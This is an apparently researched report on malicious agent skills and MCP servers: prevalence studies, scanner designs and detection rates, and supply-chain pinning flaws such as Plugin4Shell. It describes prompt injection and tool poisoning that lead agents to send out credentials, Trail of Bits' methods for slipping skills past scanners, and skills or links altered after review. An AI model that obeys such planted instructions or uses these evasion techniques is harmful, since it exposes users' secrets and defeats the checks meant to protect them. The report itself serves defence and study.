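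The remaining two made money without stealing passwords. Money-radar offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before each answer, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time. Its instructions required the agent to always use the referral links, which tracked customers for the publisher. Letssendit used many users' agents to pay cryptocurrency into a shared wallet and launch a new token. The operator could buy the token first at the lowest price, then sell once the agents' activity had attracted outside buyers.

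A money-radar user who asks an agent for advice gets a sales pitch, and nothing on the machine looks wrong. Some would still call the skill an undisclosed conflict of interest rather than malware. Unit 42 reported all five skills, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Because Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, the five cases show that attacks continued but not how common they were.

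More recently, the security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components, including code libraries, MCP servers and skills, between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, which covered the report in November, 26% of the skills that Ox flagged used prompt injection or tool poisoning (hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description). 44% of the flagged skills contained instructions for the agent to send data out, and none ran code at installation. Among flagged MCP servers, 22% used prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code at installation.

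A skill normally has no installation program in which to hide an attack, which helps explain the zero. All these percentages are shares of the components Ox had already flagged, so they show how suspicious skills work but don't measure how common such skills are.

### Weak and careless skills

Many more skills are risky than malicious. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 and found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of them. The term covered deliberate attacks, insecure code written by mistake, and patterns that might allow harm, such as overly broad access to files. Their automated scanner could not reliably tell these apart. A skill could be counted for not specifying exact versions of the libraries it used. When checked against skills the researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the scanner's positive results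 were correct.

The researchers found patterns they called high-severity in 5.2% of the skills, and they thought these strongly suggested malicious intent. Later work by Liu and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that, because suspicious patterns did not reliably show what a skill did when it ran. Security tools were a particular problem, as the scanner flagged 67.4% of them in a smaller categorised sample, often for doing what such tools are supposed to do.

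Snyk (2026), another security company, published an audit of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh on 5 February, a few days after Koi's report. It found a critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%) and some security flaw in 1,467 (36.82%). Staff manually confirmed malicious payloads in 76 skills, eight of which were still available on ClawHub. The 1,467 figure counts skills with any flaw, including an exposed password or the reading of outside web pages, but the headline on Snyk's post gives it as the number of malicious payloads. The headline also puts prompt injection at 36%, while Snyk's table puts it at 2.6% for ClawHub.

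The figure for exposed passwords and keys has changed too. Snyk's first post reported them in 10.9% of ClawHub skills. A later account of the same audit, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, gives 0.7%, or 34 skills. The 10.9% figure matches the one for suspicious downloads in the same table, so it may have been a copying error. The later account keeps the 36.82% total.

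A skill author's carelessness can expose a user's secrets. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills from the SkillsMP registry (skillsmp.com). They ran the suspicious ones in Claude Code with fake credentials and found that 520 skills (3.1% of the sample) leaked the fake credentials or contained real ones. They judged 437 of these negligent and 83 malicious.

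The most common mistake, accounting for 73.5% of the problems in the negligent skills, was a leftover debugging line that printed a password or access token to the screen. In an ordinary program, such a line might go unnoticed on the developer's own machine. But an agent's host captures the output and passes it to the model, so an attacker who can get instructions to the model can ask for the password or token. More than half of the negligent skills (237) consistently leaked only when the researchers fed them hostile content of this kind.

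In another 107 skills, the author had written a working secret, such as an access key, into the published files. Authors fixed 91.6% of these cases after the researchers contacted them, but secrets removed from the original repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies. A leaked key has to be cancelled, because copies may still contain it after it is deleted from the original repository.

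### Why the rates differ so much

Two later counts cover more registries. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that the researchers scanned 150,108 skills in seven registries and manually confirmed 400 as malicious. The antivirus company ESET (2026) scanned almost 900,000 skills between March and May and blocked more than 3,000 as malicious. The table lists these with the other main figures.

| Source | Where and when | What it counted | Share |
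|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | Malicious skills, with each copy counted | 11.9% (341 of 2,857) |
| Snyk | ClawHub and skills.sh, February 2026 | At least one critical problem | 13.4% (534 of 3,984) |
| Snyk | ClawHub and skills.sh, February 2026 | Malicious payloads confirmed by hand | 1.9% (76 of 3,984) |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | Malicious, careless or potentially dangerous patterns | 26.1% (8,126 of 31,132) |
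| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour confirmed by running the skill | 0.16% (157 of 98,380) |
| Chen and colleagues | SkillsMP, February 2026 | Leaked credentials, careless or malicious | 3.1% (520 of 17,022) |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 0.27% (400 of 150,108) |
| ESET | Popular repositories, March to May 2026 | Skills blocked as malicious | About 0.3% (over 3,000 of 900,000) |

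The 26.1% and the 0.16% come from the same two registries, about a month apart. The registries grew in that time, but the definition must explain most of the gap. One study counted anything that might be dangerous, and the other required the skill to misbehave while researchers watched. Neither figure is wrong, and a user may reasonably care about both. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) makes the case for measuring them separately, since a well-meant skill with too much access can still do damage. (The 26% in Ox Security's report is a coincidence. It has a different denominator.)

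The share of malicious skills also depends on the registry and the date. Koi's 11.9% figure describes ClawHub at the height of an attack, when the registry was small enough for a few accounts to fill a large part of it. By mid-February, Koi had found more than twice as many malicious skills, but they made up less than 8% of a much bigger marketplace. In larger collections, most counts put confirmed malicious skills at a fraction of 1% of the total.

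Researchers disagreed about the share of malicious skills even on early ClawHub. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed carried malicious payloads. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, identified 49 as likely malicious, or 1.9%. Snyk's count of 76 gives the same percentage, but its *Technical Report* (2026) explains that staff did not have time to review every skill their scanner had flagged. Koi's figure is probably more accurate for that week, because Koi checked the whole marketplace and published the names of the skills it counted.

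Security tools are also hard to classify. ESET's malicious group includes skills for attacking a company's network, which authorised testers also use, while Liu and colleagues treated most such tools as benign. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) separates security tools from malicious skills. Among 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, the researchers found 82 (0.06%) that hid a malicious payload behind a legitimate-looking function.

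The highest rates of flagged skills come from the marketplaces' own warnings. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. For 2,887 high-risk alerts where the surrounding GitHub project was available, the researchers checked whether the project explained the skill's behaviour. Only 15 of these alerts (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The result is weak evidence about ClawHub, which hosts uploads itself and so often has no such project to examine. A careful attacker could also build a project that appears to explain a malicious skill's behaviour. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that nearly half the skills on any marketplace are malicious.

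These rates don't measure a particular user's chance of having installed a malicious skill. Snyk told readers that a skill installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, but that would be true only if people picked skills at random. Snyk found no critical problems when it checked the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. Choosing popular skills offers some protection, though attackers can fake popularity.

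### Vendors, downloads and victims

Koi, Antiy, Snyk, ESET, Ox Security and Palo Alto Networks all sell defences against the threats they reported. Palo Alto now sells Koi's product, which Unit 42 recommends at the end of its report. The studies by Liu, Chen, Holzbauer and their colleagues come mainly from universities. Snyk's headline shows why it is worth checking what a vendor with a commercial interest has counted, but that interest does not make ClawHavoc doubtful. Koi and Antiy both traced the Mac malware to Atomic Stealer and published details that others could check. Chen and colleagues also found a skill on SkillsMP that fetched code from the same server.

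It is much less clear how many people the attacks harmed. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still on ClawHub, with 14,285 downloads in total. That count may include downloads by researchers, automated copying and repeat downloads by the same person, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate the numbers. In the main campaign, the malware could run only after the person who downloaded a skill, or their agent, also followed the false installation steps. Koi gives no count of infected machines, and Snyk says it does not assume that every malicious skill led to a successful attack.

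## Scanning skills before installation

A scanner examines a skill before anyone installs it and reports whether it looks dangerous. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists the scanners that registries use. ClawHub shows results from its own rule engine and from scanners made by NVIDIA and Tencent, while skills.sh uses services from Gen, Snyk and Socket. SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files, runs no scanner, and neither does skills.rest.

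### What scanners read and what they miss

Rule-based scanners check a skill's files for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. Some also trace where data goes in the code, for instance from a password file to a web request. Scanners report each match with a severity, and often give an overall verdict. A scan takes a fraction of a second, and anyone can check why a rule fired. But rules don't account for an action's purpose. The same command can clear out an old build folder or delete a user's work, and a rule that treats the word "ignore" as a sign of prompt injection will match many harmless sentences.

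Model-based scanners give the package to a language model and ask it to find anything harmful. The model can compare the skill's description with its instructions and scripts, and it explains its findings in prose. Cisco's scanner runs rules first, then puts the skill's contents into one prompt, leaving out whatever exceeds its size limits. The model can add to the rules' findings or raise their severity, but it can't remove them. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses an agent that searches the files, checks the code against SKILL.md, and then reviews its own findings to remove false alarms.

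A model can't judge files that the scanner leaves out or content that the skill will download later, and it can't verify the publisher's claims about facts outside the package. Results also vary greatly between models. When Yang and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard on a set of real malicious skills, its F1 score was 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. F1 rewards catching attacks and penalises false alarms, and its maximum is 1. In some of the misses across the scanners they studied, the model had found the attack but then rated the danger too low or dismissed the finding on review.

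Sandbox scanners install the skill in an isolated environment, have an agent use it, and record the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. Disguising a script helps the attacker much less here, because the scanner records what the script does. But the scanner misses any attack that doesn't start during the trial.

*Scan Before You Install* (2026) points out that most scanners, whatever their method, examine skills one at a time. They therefore miss harm that arises only when installed skills pass content to one another.

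### The Trail of Bits tests

*The sorry state of skill distribution*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in June 2026, describes how the firm's researchers got four malicious skills past public scanners. One passed both checks that ClawHub then used, Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal and a language model acting as a guard. Two others passed Cisco's scanner and all three services on skills.sh. The fourth reliably got past pattern rules and often got past language models. Three of the four took less than an hour in total to devise and build.

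The malicious skill passed ClawHub's checks because the guard model never received the harmful code. Running a model over long files takes a lot of compute, so scanners truncate them, and the harmful code came after the cutoff.

Scanners also skip file types they can't interpret. Cisco's rules ignored hidden files and treated compiled code and images as opaque, although an agent may run the code or read the images. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five scanners on 36 skills whose harmful instructions were in pictures. No scanner flagged more than 11.1% of the skills, and most alerts were about material also present in the clean versions. ClawHub avoids some of this problem, with little inconvenience to honest authors, by accepting only file types on a list that excludes compiled programs and archives.

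The hardest problem is a cover story that the model can't check. One test skill changed where a developer's tools fetch code libraries, and described the new address as a company's internal server. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model, Cisco's scanner rated the change as low risk and the skill as safe. Its report covered the risk that someone might hijack the address later, but not the possibility that the publisher was hostile from the start. As with the backup instruction in *Skill-Inject*, nothing in the package could show who owned the server.

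The researchers needed several hours of trial and error to find wording that worked for this skill. They could keep trying because anyone can download Cisco's scanner and run it privately. An attacker can do the same, revising a skill until it passes and then publishing it. Trail of Bits later contributed a strict mode to Cisco's scanner that rejects files it can't scan. This stops the compiled-code trick but not the cover story, which was in ordinary text.

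A legitimate skill can look worse than any of these. Anthropic's official skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files include a script that makes the office program LibreOffice work in sandboxes that block a type of connection it needs. The script compiles a small library and forces LibreOffice to load it, a technique that malware also uses. One of Cisco's rules rated this as medium risk, and the model accepted the script's explanation and rated it low. The model was right this time, but it had relied on the same kind of unverified explanation that misled it about the library server. (The script is also a real weak point, since an attacker able to plant a substitute library in the sandbox could get it run.)

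### Detection rates

Four hand-made skills show that scanners can fail, but they are too few to measure how often. *MalSkillBench* reports the largest test, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. An automated system wrote 3,214 of the malicious skills, and the researchers kept only generated skills whose intended behaviour they could confirm in a test run. The table gives results for seven of the twelve scanner configurations.

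| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and model | 98.4% | 23.4% (937) |
| Cisco, with model | Rules and model | 92.7% | 36.6% (1,465) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.6% | 15.5% (620) |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% (2,542) |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% (384) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% (82) |
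| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% (4) |

No scanner in the table catches most attacks without also flagging a large share of harmless skills. VirusTotal raised only four false alarms, but it had an advantage because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

Most scanners caught a smaller share of attacks when the attack was in a skill's prose instructions than when it was in code. Cisco's rules caught 46.9% of code attacks and 18.7% of prose attacks, while AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% and 74.8%. Sentry's full mode still caught 97.6% of prose attacks, although the paper's abstract says the strongest scanner collapses on them.

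The choice of test set can reverse the ranking. VirusTotal's detection rate rose to 87.9% on the 703 real malicious skills in the collection. It caught 99.3% of those that delivered malware, which were the great majority, but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials directly. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of real attacks, the 157 that Liu and colleagues had confirmed by running them. Cisco's rules caught 7.2% of these. Adding a small language model raised this to 81.5%, but the combination also flagged 26.4% of harmless skills. Ou and colleagues' own scanner, which can run entirely on a local computer, caught 73.7% of the attacks and flagged 4.8% of harmless skills.

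Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, studied the limits of analysis without a language model. Their scanner combines pattern matching with statistical tests for encoded content, data tracing, a check for unusual combinations of libraries, and a comparison of the code with the skill's description. They tested it on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones that they had built themselves, and it caught 62% of the attacks. It detected 93% of the skills that sent data out, but only five of the twelve prompt injections and none of the eleven skills that destroyed files or permissions on the user's machine. Those last two groups are small. The scanner missed the destructive skills because clean-up scripts routinely use the same commands.

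Using only their SKILL.md files, the same scanner flagged 1.75% of 138,133 real skills. Chen and colleagues read the highest-scoring ones and found that most were legitimate security tools.

*MalSkills* combines program analysis with a language model to detect attacks spread across several files. In the paper's example, a troubleshooting skill asks the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each file looks reasonable by itself. The scanner builds a graph of how data moves between these operations, and the model classifies the whole workflow as malicious or harmless. On 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills from ClawHub, the scanner caught 92 and wrongly flagged five. Without the model's final classification, it caught 82 and wrongly flagged 49, so on this test set that step mainly reduced false alarms.

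*MalSkills* searched about 150,000 real skills across seven registries and flagged 620. The researchers confirmed 400 of these as malicious, including 262 from the three registries that already advertised security checks.

Yang and colleagues' November 2026 comparison shows that the trade-off remains. The best scanner then in use at a registry, Cisco's with Qwen3.6, missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. The community tool skill-vetter, which no registry in the study had adopted, missed 7.0% and flagged 6.3%.

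### SkillDetonate

An attacker can rework a malicious skill's text and files without changing what it does. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found that at least one such method got over 90% of skills past each of eight scanners. They therefore built SkillDetonate, which judges a skill by its effects when an agent runs it rather than by its appearance.

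SkillDetonate puts a skill in a container with an ordinary coding agent and records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. The container holds no real secrets. If the skill or the agent tries to read a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, a special file system returns a unique marker instead of the file's contents.

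If a process reads a marked file, SkillDetonate treats anything the process later writes as marked too, so compressing or encrypting the data doesn't hide where it came from. The marker also lets SkillDetonate trace data through the model's context. The agent sees the marker instead of the real key, so if the marker later appears in one of the agent's commands, the data must have come from the sensitive file.

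Some skills write new instructions for the agent while running, and a scanner that reads only the original package would miss them. SkillDetonate watches for new instruction files in the skill's folder and passes them to the same agent session, so the agent also carries them out under observation.

The verdict depends only on two policies, and the agent's own assessment of the skill doesn't affect it. Under the confidentiality policy, marked data must not reach a network address outside an approved list. Under the integrity policy, the skill may write only to approved folders and may not install or run programs from untrusted sources.

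SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of the synthetic attacks from *SkillJect*, in original and disguised forms. It wrongly flagged three of 150 harmless test items (2%). Without the markers, false alarms rose to 16%, because many harmless skills touch a sensitive file or use the network without sending the file anywhere. Without the step that runs newly written instructions, detection of skills that relied on such instructions fell from 95.3% to 30%.

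Ji and colleagues tested real attacks using the 622 malicious skills from *MalSkillBench* whose effects they could reproduce in a Linux sandbox. Detection averaged 87.3% and varied little between original and disguised versions. Most misses occurred because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it. Testing with a cautious agent can therefore miss attacks that the user's own agent, which may follow instructions more readily, would carry out. Other misses occurred because the attack needed a server or account that didn't exist in the sandbox, or because the run reached its 15-minute limit. A skill can also try to detect that it is being tested and avoid doing anything malicious during the test.

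Each skill took about two and a half minutes to test. ClawHub had roughly 85,000 skills when Yang and colleagues collected its scan reports, so testing them all once would take one machine about five months, or a hundred machines a day and a half. A large registry could manage that, though repeating the runs to catch more behaviour would multiply the machine time.

Sandbox evidence also helps when a model makes the final decision. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) gave a model the skill's text, the results of a rule-based scan and a record of a sandboxed trial run. The model caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of 60 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner with a small model caught just as many malicious skills but flagged 40 of the harmless ones. The trial run improved the results most, but the researchers warn that one clean run doesn't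 show that a skill is harmless.

### What an alarm is worth

How likely a scanner's warning is to be correct depends on both the scanner and how common malicious skills are. If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of warnings that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a scanner with a 97% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate checks 100,000 skills. The table compares the results when 0.16% of the skills are malicious, the share Liu and colleagues confirmed in two registries, with those when 12% are, roughly ClawHub's share at the height of ClawHavoc.

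| | 0.16% malicious | 12% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 12,000 |
| True alarms | 155 | 11,640 |
| False alarms | 1,997 | 1,760 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 7% | 87% |

When malicious skills are rare, raising the detection rate hardly changes the share of alarms that are true. In the first column, detecting every malicious skill would add five true alarms, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about a thousand false ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.16% for half the alarms to be true.

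*MalSkills* came close to that rate on real registries. Its 220 false alarms were about 0.15% of the skills it scanned, compared with 5% on its test set of popular skills, which seem to have been unusually hard to clear. SkillDetonate might also do better in ordinary use than its test suggests. It raised three false alarms in 150, so its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 6%. In the first column, 28% of alarms would be true at the lower rate and 3% at the higher. The prevalence is uncertain too. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills behind the 0.16% figure and judged only 95 of them clearly malicious. Using that count would lower the 7% to between 4% and 5%.

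NVIDIA's scanner, one of those that registries use, already advises against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub. If users find that most of these warnings are false, they will probably start to ignore them.

A clean result is more informative. At 0.16% prevalence, and with SkillDetonate detecting 87% of real attacks, a clean result lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 4,800. This estimate holds only if attackers haven't tested their skills against the scanner first.

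### Open registries and curated collections

Trail of Bits concludes that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills. For agents that do sensitive work, the firm recommends that organisations approve a small collection of their own skills instead of using ClawHub, skills.sh and similar marketplaces. It publishes one such collection, skills-curated. Anthropic lets organisations manage the plugins available to their staff.

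Ji and colleagues also reject static scanning as a basis for trust, but would keep it as a basic precaution. Chen and colleagues propose using it as a filter. Their rules can process more than 100 skills a second. A language model would then examine the few that look suspicious, and a sandbox would contain any malicious skills that get through. A registry with tens of thousands of skills needs a filter like this because nobody will read them all. Even crude scanning can remove mass-produced attacks such as ClawHavoc, protecting people who would never look for a curated collection.

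An organisation has an easier job because it needs only the skills its staff will use. If it considers 50, a scanner with a 2% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag about one, and a person can read all 50. The reviewer can also find out who wrote a skill and whether the company owns the server it contacts, which the model in Cisco's scanner could not check. This is a strong reason to prefer a curated collection for agents with access to valuable data, and to use scanners to help the people reviewing it.

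Curators can also make mistakes. Hookify, the plugin that let project files steer an agent, was in Anthropic's official marketplace. None of these studies measured how often human reviewers miss an attack. A small collection may lack a skill that someone needs, which could send them back to the open registries. Approval covers only the version the reviewer read, so it offers little protection if the publisher can later change the files.

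## Pinning and updates: is the reviewed code the code that runs?

An agent may run a skill for months after a reviewer examines it, and the skill can change in that time. Programmers call this kind of problem "time of check to time of use."

Four things can change after the review. The publisher, or someone who has broken into the publisher's account, can edit the files in the repository. The repository can pass to a new owner. Maintainers can release new versions of the outside libraries that a skill or an MCP server relies on. The owner of a web page that the skill sends the agent to can rewrite the page.

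Installers often don't pin the code they install. Red Hat warns that a Claude Code plugin can be installed without a version pin or content hash, so reinstalling it fetches whatever is on the repository's main branch at that moment. AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026) reports that the security company Orca tested three attacks on a skills marketplace. Orca's skills passed the marketplace's security audits, and one of the attacks then made a skill harmful through a later update. The malicious skills ran code on real users' systems.

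### Hashes, lockfiles, signatures and provenance

Git, the version-control system behind most skills, stores a project as a series of snapshots called commits. It identifies each commit by a hash, a 40-character string calculated from the files and their history, so changing even one letter in a file produces a different hash. A branch, such as "main", is a label that moves as the publisher adds commits, and the publisher can also move a version tag, such as "v1.0". Pinning a plugin to a branch or tag therefore doesn't guarantee that the user gets the reviewed code. Pinning it to a commit hash specifies exactly which files the user should get, and the host can confirm that the user got them by checking the downloaded files against the hash. If they match, the files are the same ones that were reviewed, though the review itself may have missed problems.

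A lockfile does the same for dependencies by listing the exact version of every library a program uses, including those that other libraries bring in. A hash-pinned lockfile also records a hash of each download, so an installer that follows it will reject a library whose contents have changed. It gives no protection for libraries that aren't listed, or when the installer ignores it.

Publishers sign files with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed these exact files. It doesn't show that the files are safe, or that the person using the key was its rightful owner. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announces that Copilot's coding agent now signs every commit it makes, and that GitHub labels these commits "Verified". The label means that the agent made the commit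 and nobody altered it afterwards, so a commit would still carry the label if a hostile skill had steered the agent.

A provenance record is a signed statement of where a package came from, usually naming the source repository, the commit and the system that built it. It can expose a package built from code other than the published source. This is useful for a compiled MCP server, but less so for most skills, which come straight from a repository with no build step. The record can also be accurate when the source itself has always contained a harmful instruction.

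The table shows which changes each measure would catch, assuming that the host performs the check.

| What changes | Commit hash | Hash-pinned lockfile | Signature or provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the repository | Caught | Not covered | Caught only if the person making the change lacks the key |
| The owner | Caught once the files differ | Not covered | Caught if the host remembers the old owner's key |
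| Dependencies | Not covered | Caught | Caught only for signed libraries, and only against outsiders |
| Pages fetched while running | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Skills that turned malicious later

Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells agent security, found attackers adding malicious instructions to skills after publishing them on skills.sh, the registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers copied existing skills and gave the copies names that a user might mistake for the originals. The copies did nothing malicious at first, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. A scan of that first version would have found nothing malicious. Once the skills had built up a respectable number of downloads, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect SSH keys, cloud and database credentials and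 other secrets, and send them out.

One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total, but like ClawHub's download counts, that figure can include repeat, automated and faked installations. Anyone who installed a copy before the attackers changed it, and never updated, still has the harmless version. Those who got the malicious version lost data only if their agent loaded the skill and followed it. Zenity could not say how many people had fallen victim, and the install total can't be used to estimate that number.

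Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Copies remained on users' machines and in other repositories, and people have to delete those by hand. Zenity also found hundreds of names reserved, apparently for later attacks, with empty packages that would pass any review.

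### When the owner changes

A skill can also change hands without its address changing. When a developer renames a GitHub account, the old username becomes available. An attacker can then register it and recreate the repository, so the marketplace's existing link leads to the attacker's files (CraftedSignal, 2026). CraftedSignal reports 121 skills in seven repositories that were vulnerable to this attack. None was especially popular, and the most downloaded had 2,032 downloads.

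The security company AIR gives much larger figures for what it calls SkillJacking. Its later report, *Plugin4Shell*, summarises the result as 925 skills "hijacked out from under their maintainers" through their repositories, which AIR says affected 134,000 agents. The summary doesn't make clear whether AIR hijacked the skills as a demonstration or found that others had. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* says that AIR demonstrated this kind of takeover and also found skills that had already been hijacked. This would be one of the largest known compromises of agent skills if attackers were responsible, but if AIR was, the figure of 925 is a measure of how many skills were vulnerable.

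Commit hashes are a good solution to both problems. A new owner who publishes different files produces different hashes, so a host that requests the reviewed commit should fail to find it and stop. Marketplaces adopted hash pinning for this reason, but in September 2026 AIR showed that four of the most widely used coding agents had implemented it badly.

### Plugin4Shell

AIR named a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI Plugin4Shell. Each agent's host requested the pinned commit from Git, then installed the result without checking that it was the right commit. A Git branch can have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. In the first three agents, if a branch had the same name as the pinned commit's hash, the request could resolve to the branch. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but used an ambiguous name in the next step. In all four agents, someone who controlled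 the plugin's repository could therefore get different code installed while the pin still appeared to hold.

The hosts did not compare the checked-out commit with the pin. After the checkout, the host should use Git to find which commit is in the working folder and abort if it differs from the pin. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, says this fix takes one line of code.

The attacker has to control the plugin's repository, but a pin exists to protect users from anyone with that control, whether a dishonest publisher or someone who has taken over an honest publisher's account. AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, which is odd because CraftedSignal had written about renamed accounts in March.

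The attack could also reach plugins that people had installed long before. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the faulty checkout. An attacker could submit a harmless new version, wait for the marketplace to approve it and move the pin, and have the agents fetch different code without the user clicking on anything. An organisation that reviewed every update would also be exposed, because moving the pin to the reviewed version triggers the download.

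GitHub refuses to create branches with names that look like full commit hashes, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them, according to Help Net Security. Plugins hosted on GitHub were therefore safe from the version of the attack that worked on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. A marketplace could accept only hosts with GitHub's rule, but AIR points out that this would ban hosts the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI's users, so a complete fix has to be made in the agent.

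AIR notified the four vendors in June. The most recent check in the table is from 27 September, when Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages.

| Agent | Status | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, released 29 July | OpenAI's changelog lists a change that verifies plugin checkouts |
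| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | GitHub replied that its platform blocks branches named like hashes |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring it and directs users to Antigravity |

The Codex release date comes from Tech Dev Notes (2026). IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's reply and AIR's answer that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. AIR's argument is stronger, because in October GitHub's Copilot documentation still described a plugin pinned to a commit as immune to branch moves and, on the same page, listed "any Git URL" as a valid source. Until Microsoft adds the check, Copilot users can avoid the known attack by installing plugins only from GitHub.

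People still running Gemini CLI will stay exposed. Help Net Security reports that Antigravity lacks the pinning system the attack relies on, so switching to it avoids this flaw but doesn't give users a working pin.

By late September, none of the vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier companies use to track known vulnerabilities. A company that relies on CVE numbers or Anthropic's release notes to decide what to update would not have known to install the fix.

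### A pinned server with 15 sets of dependencies

A host can install the right commit and still run code that nobody reviewed. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that Corelight, a network-security company, discovered this in its own lab. An administrator's workstation was set to run one fixed release of an MCP server. Over five weeks, with no change to its settings, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the library that handles encryption.

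The cause was uvx, the launcher that started the server by downloading a Python package and running it. The server's developers had supplied a hash-pinned lockfile, but uvx didn't use it. It installed the release named in the settings, but whenever it rebuilt the environment, it selected versions of the roughly 60 dependencies again from the Python Package Index, a public registry. Pinning the release therefore fixed little beyond the server's own code.

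None of the 15 sets is reported to have been malicious, and most of the changes were presumably ordinary updates. But such changes could include a hijacked library release. Hijacked releases often stay up for only minutes or hours, so the risk of installing one depends heavily on how often a machine rebuilds. Corelight found 19 builds of one pinned release in a workstation's cache, about one every two days. If machines rebuild at random times at that rate, about 6 in 100 would install a hijacked release that stays up for three hours.

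This code would have had valuable access. The MCP servers on Corelight's workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall, more than 1,600 times in one week. Attackers are already interested. In June 2026, a self-spreading program on the Python Package Index hit packages with MCP-related names and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

Corelight then looked at 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, some at every launch and others only when someone installed the server or built an image of it. The total combines these cases, although their levels of risk are quite different. James Lagermann, who led the work, says that every administrator he has talked to was using at least one affected server, but he doesn't say how many he asked.

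A single line of prose can give a skill the same problem. The security company Aikido found instructions to run a nonexistent package, react-codeshift, in skills across 237 repositories. A language model had apparently invented the name, and people had copied it. Agents were already trying to download the package when Aikido's researcher registered the name. An attacker who had registered it first could have supplied malicious code to those agents without editing any skill, and pinning the skills would have preserved the bad instruction.

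### A link that changed after review

None of these measures covers a web page that the agent reads during a task. AIR tested this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a company's web page with Google's design tool Stitch. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) checked AIR's account against the public record on GitHub, including the skill file and the request to add it to a marketplace.

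The file contained no malicious code. Its instructions were for the agent to consult the documentation for Stitch's programming kit, treat it as the authority on setup, install whatever was missing, and spare the user the technical details. Each instruction is reasonable for a new and fast-changing product. But the documentation link led to AIR's own address, which contained "stitch". *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner*, a German account of the experiment, reports that the link at first forwarded to Google's real documentation. After the skill had spread, AIR replaced the page with its own.

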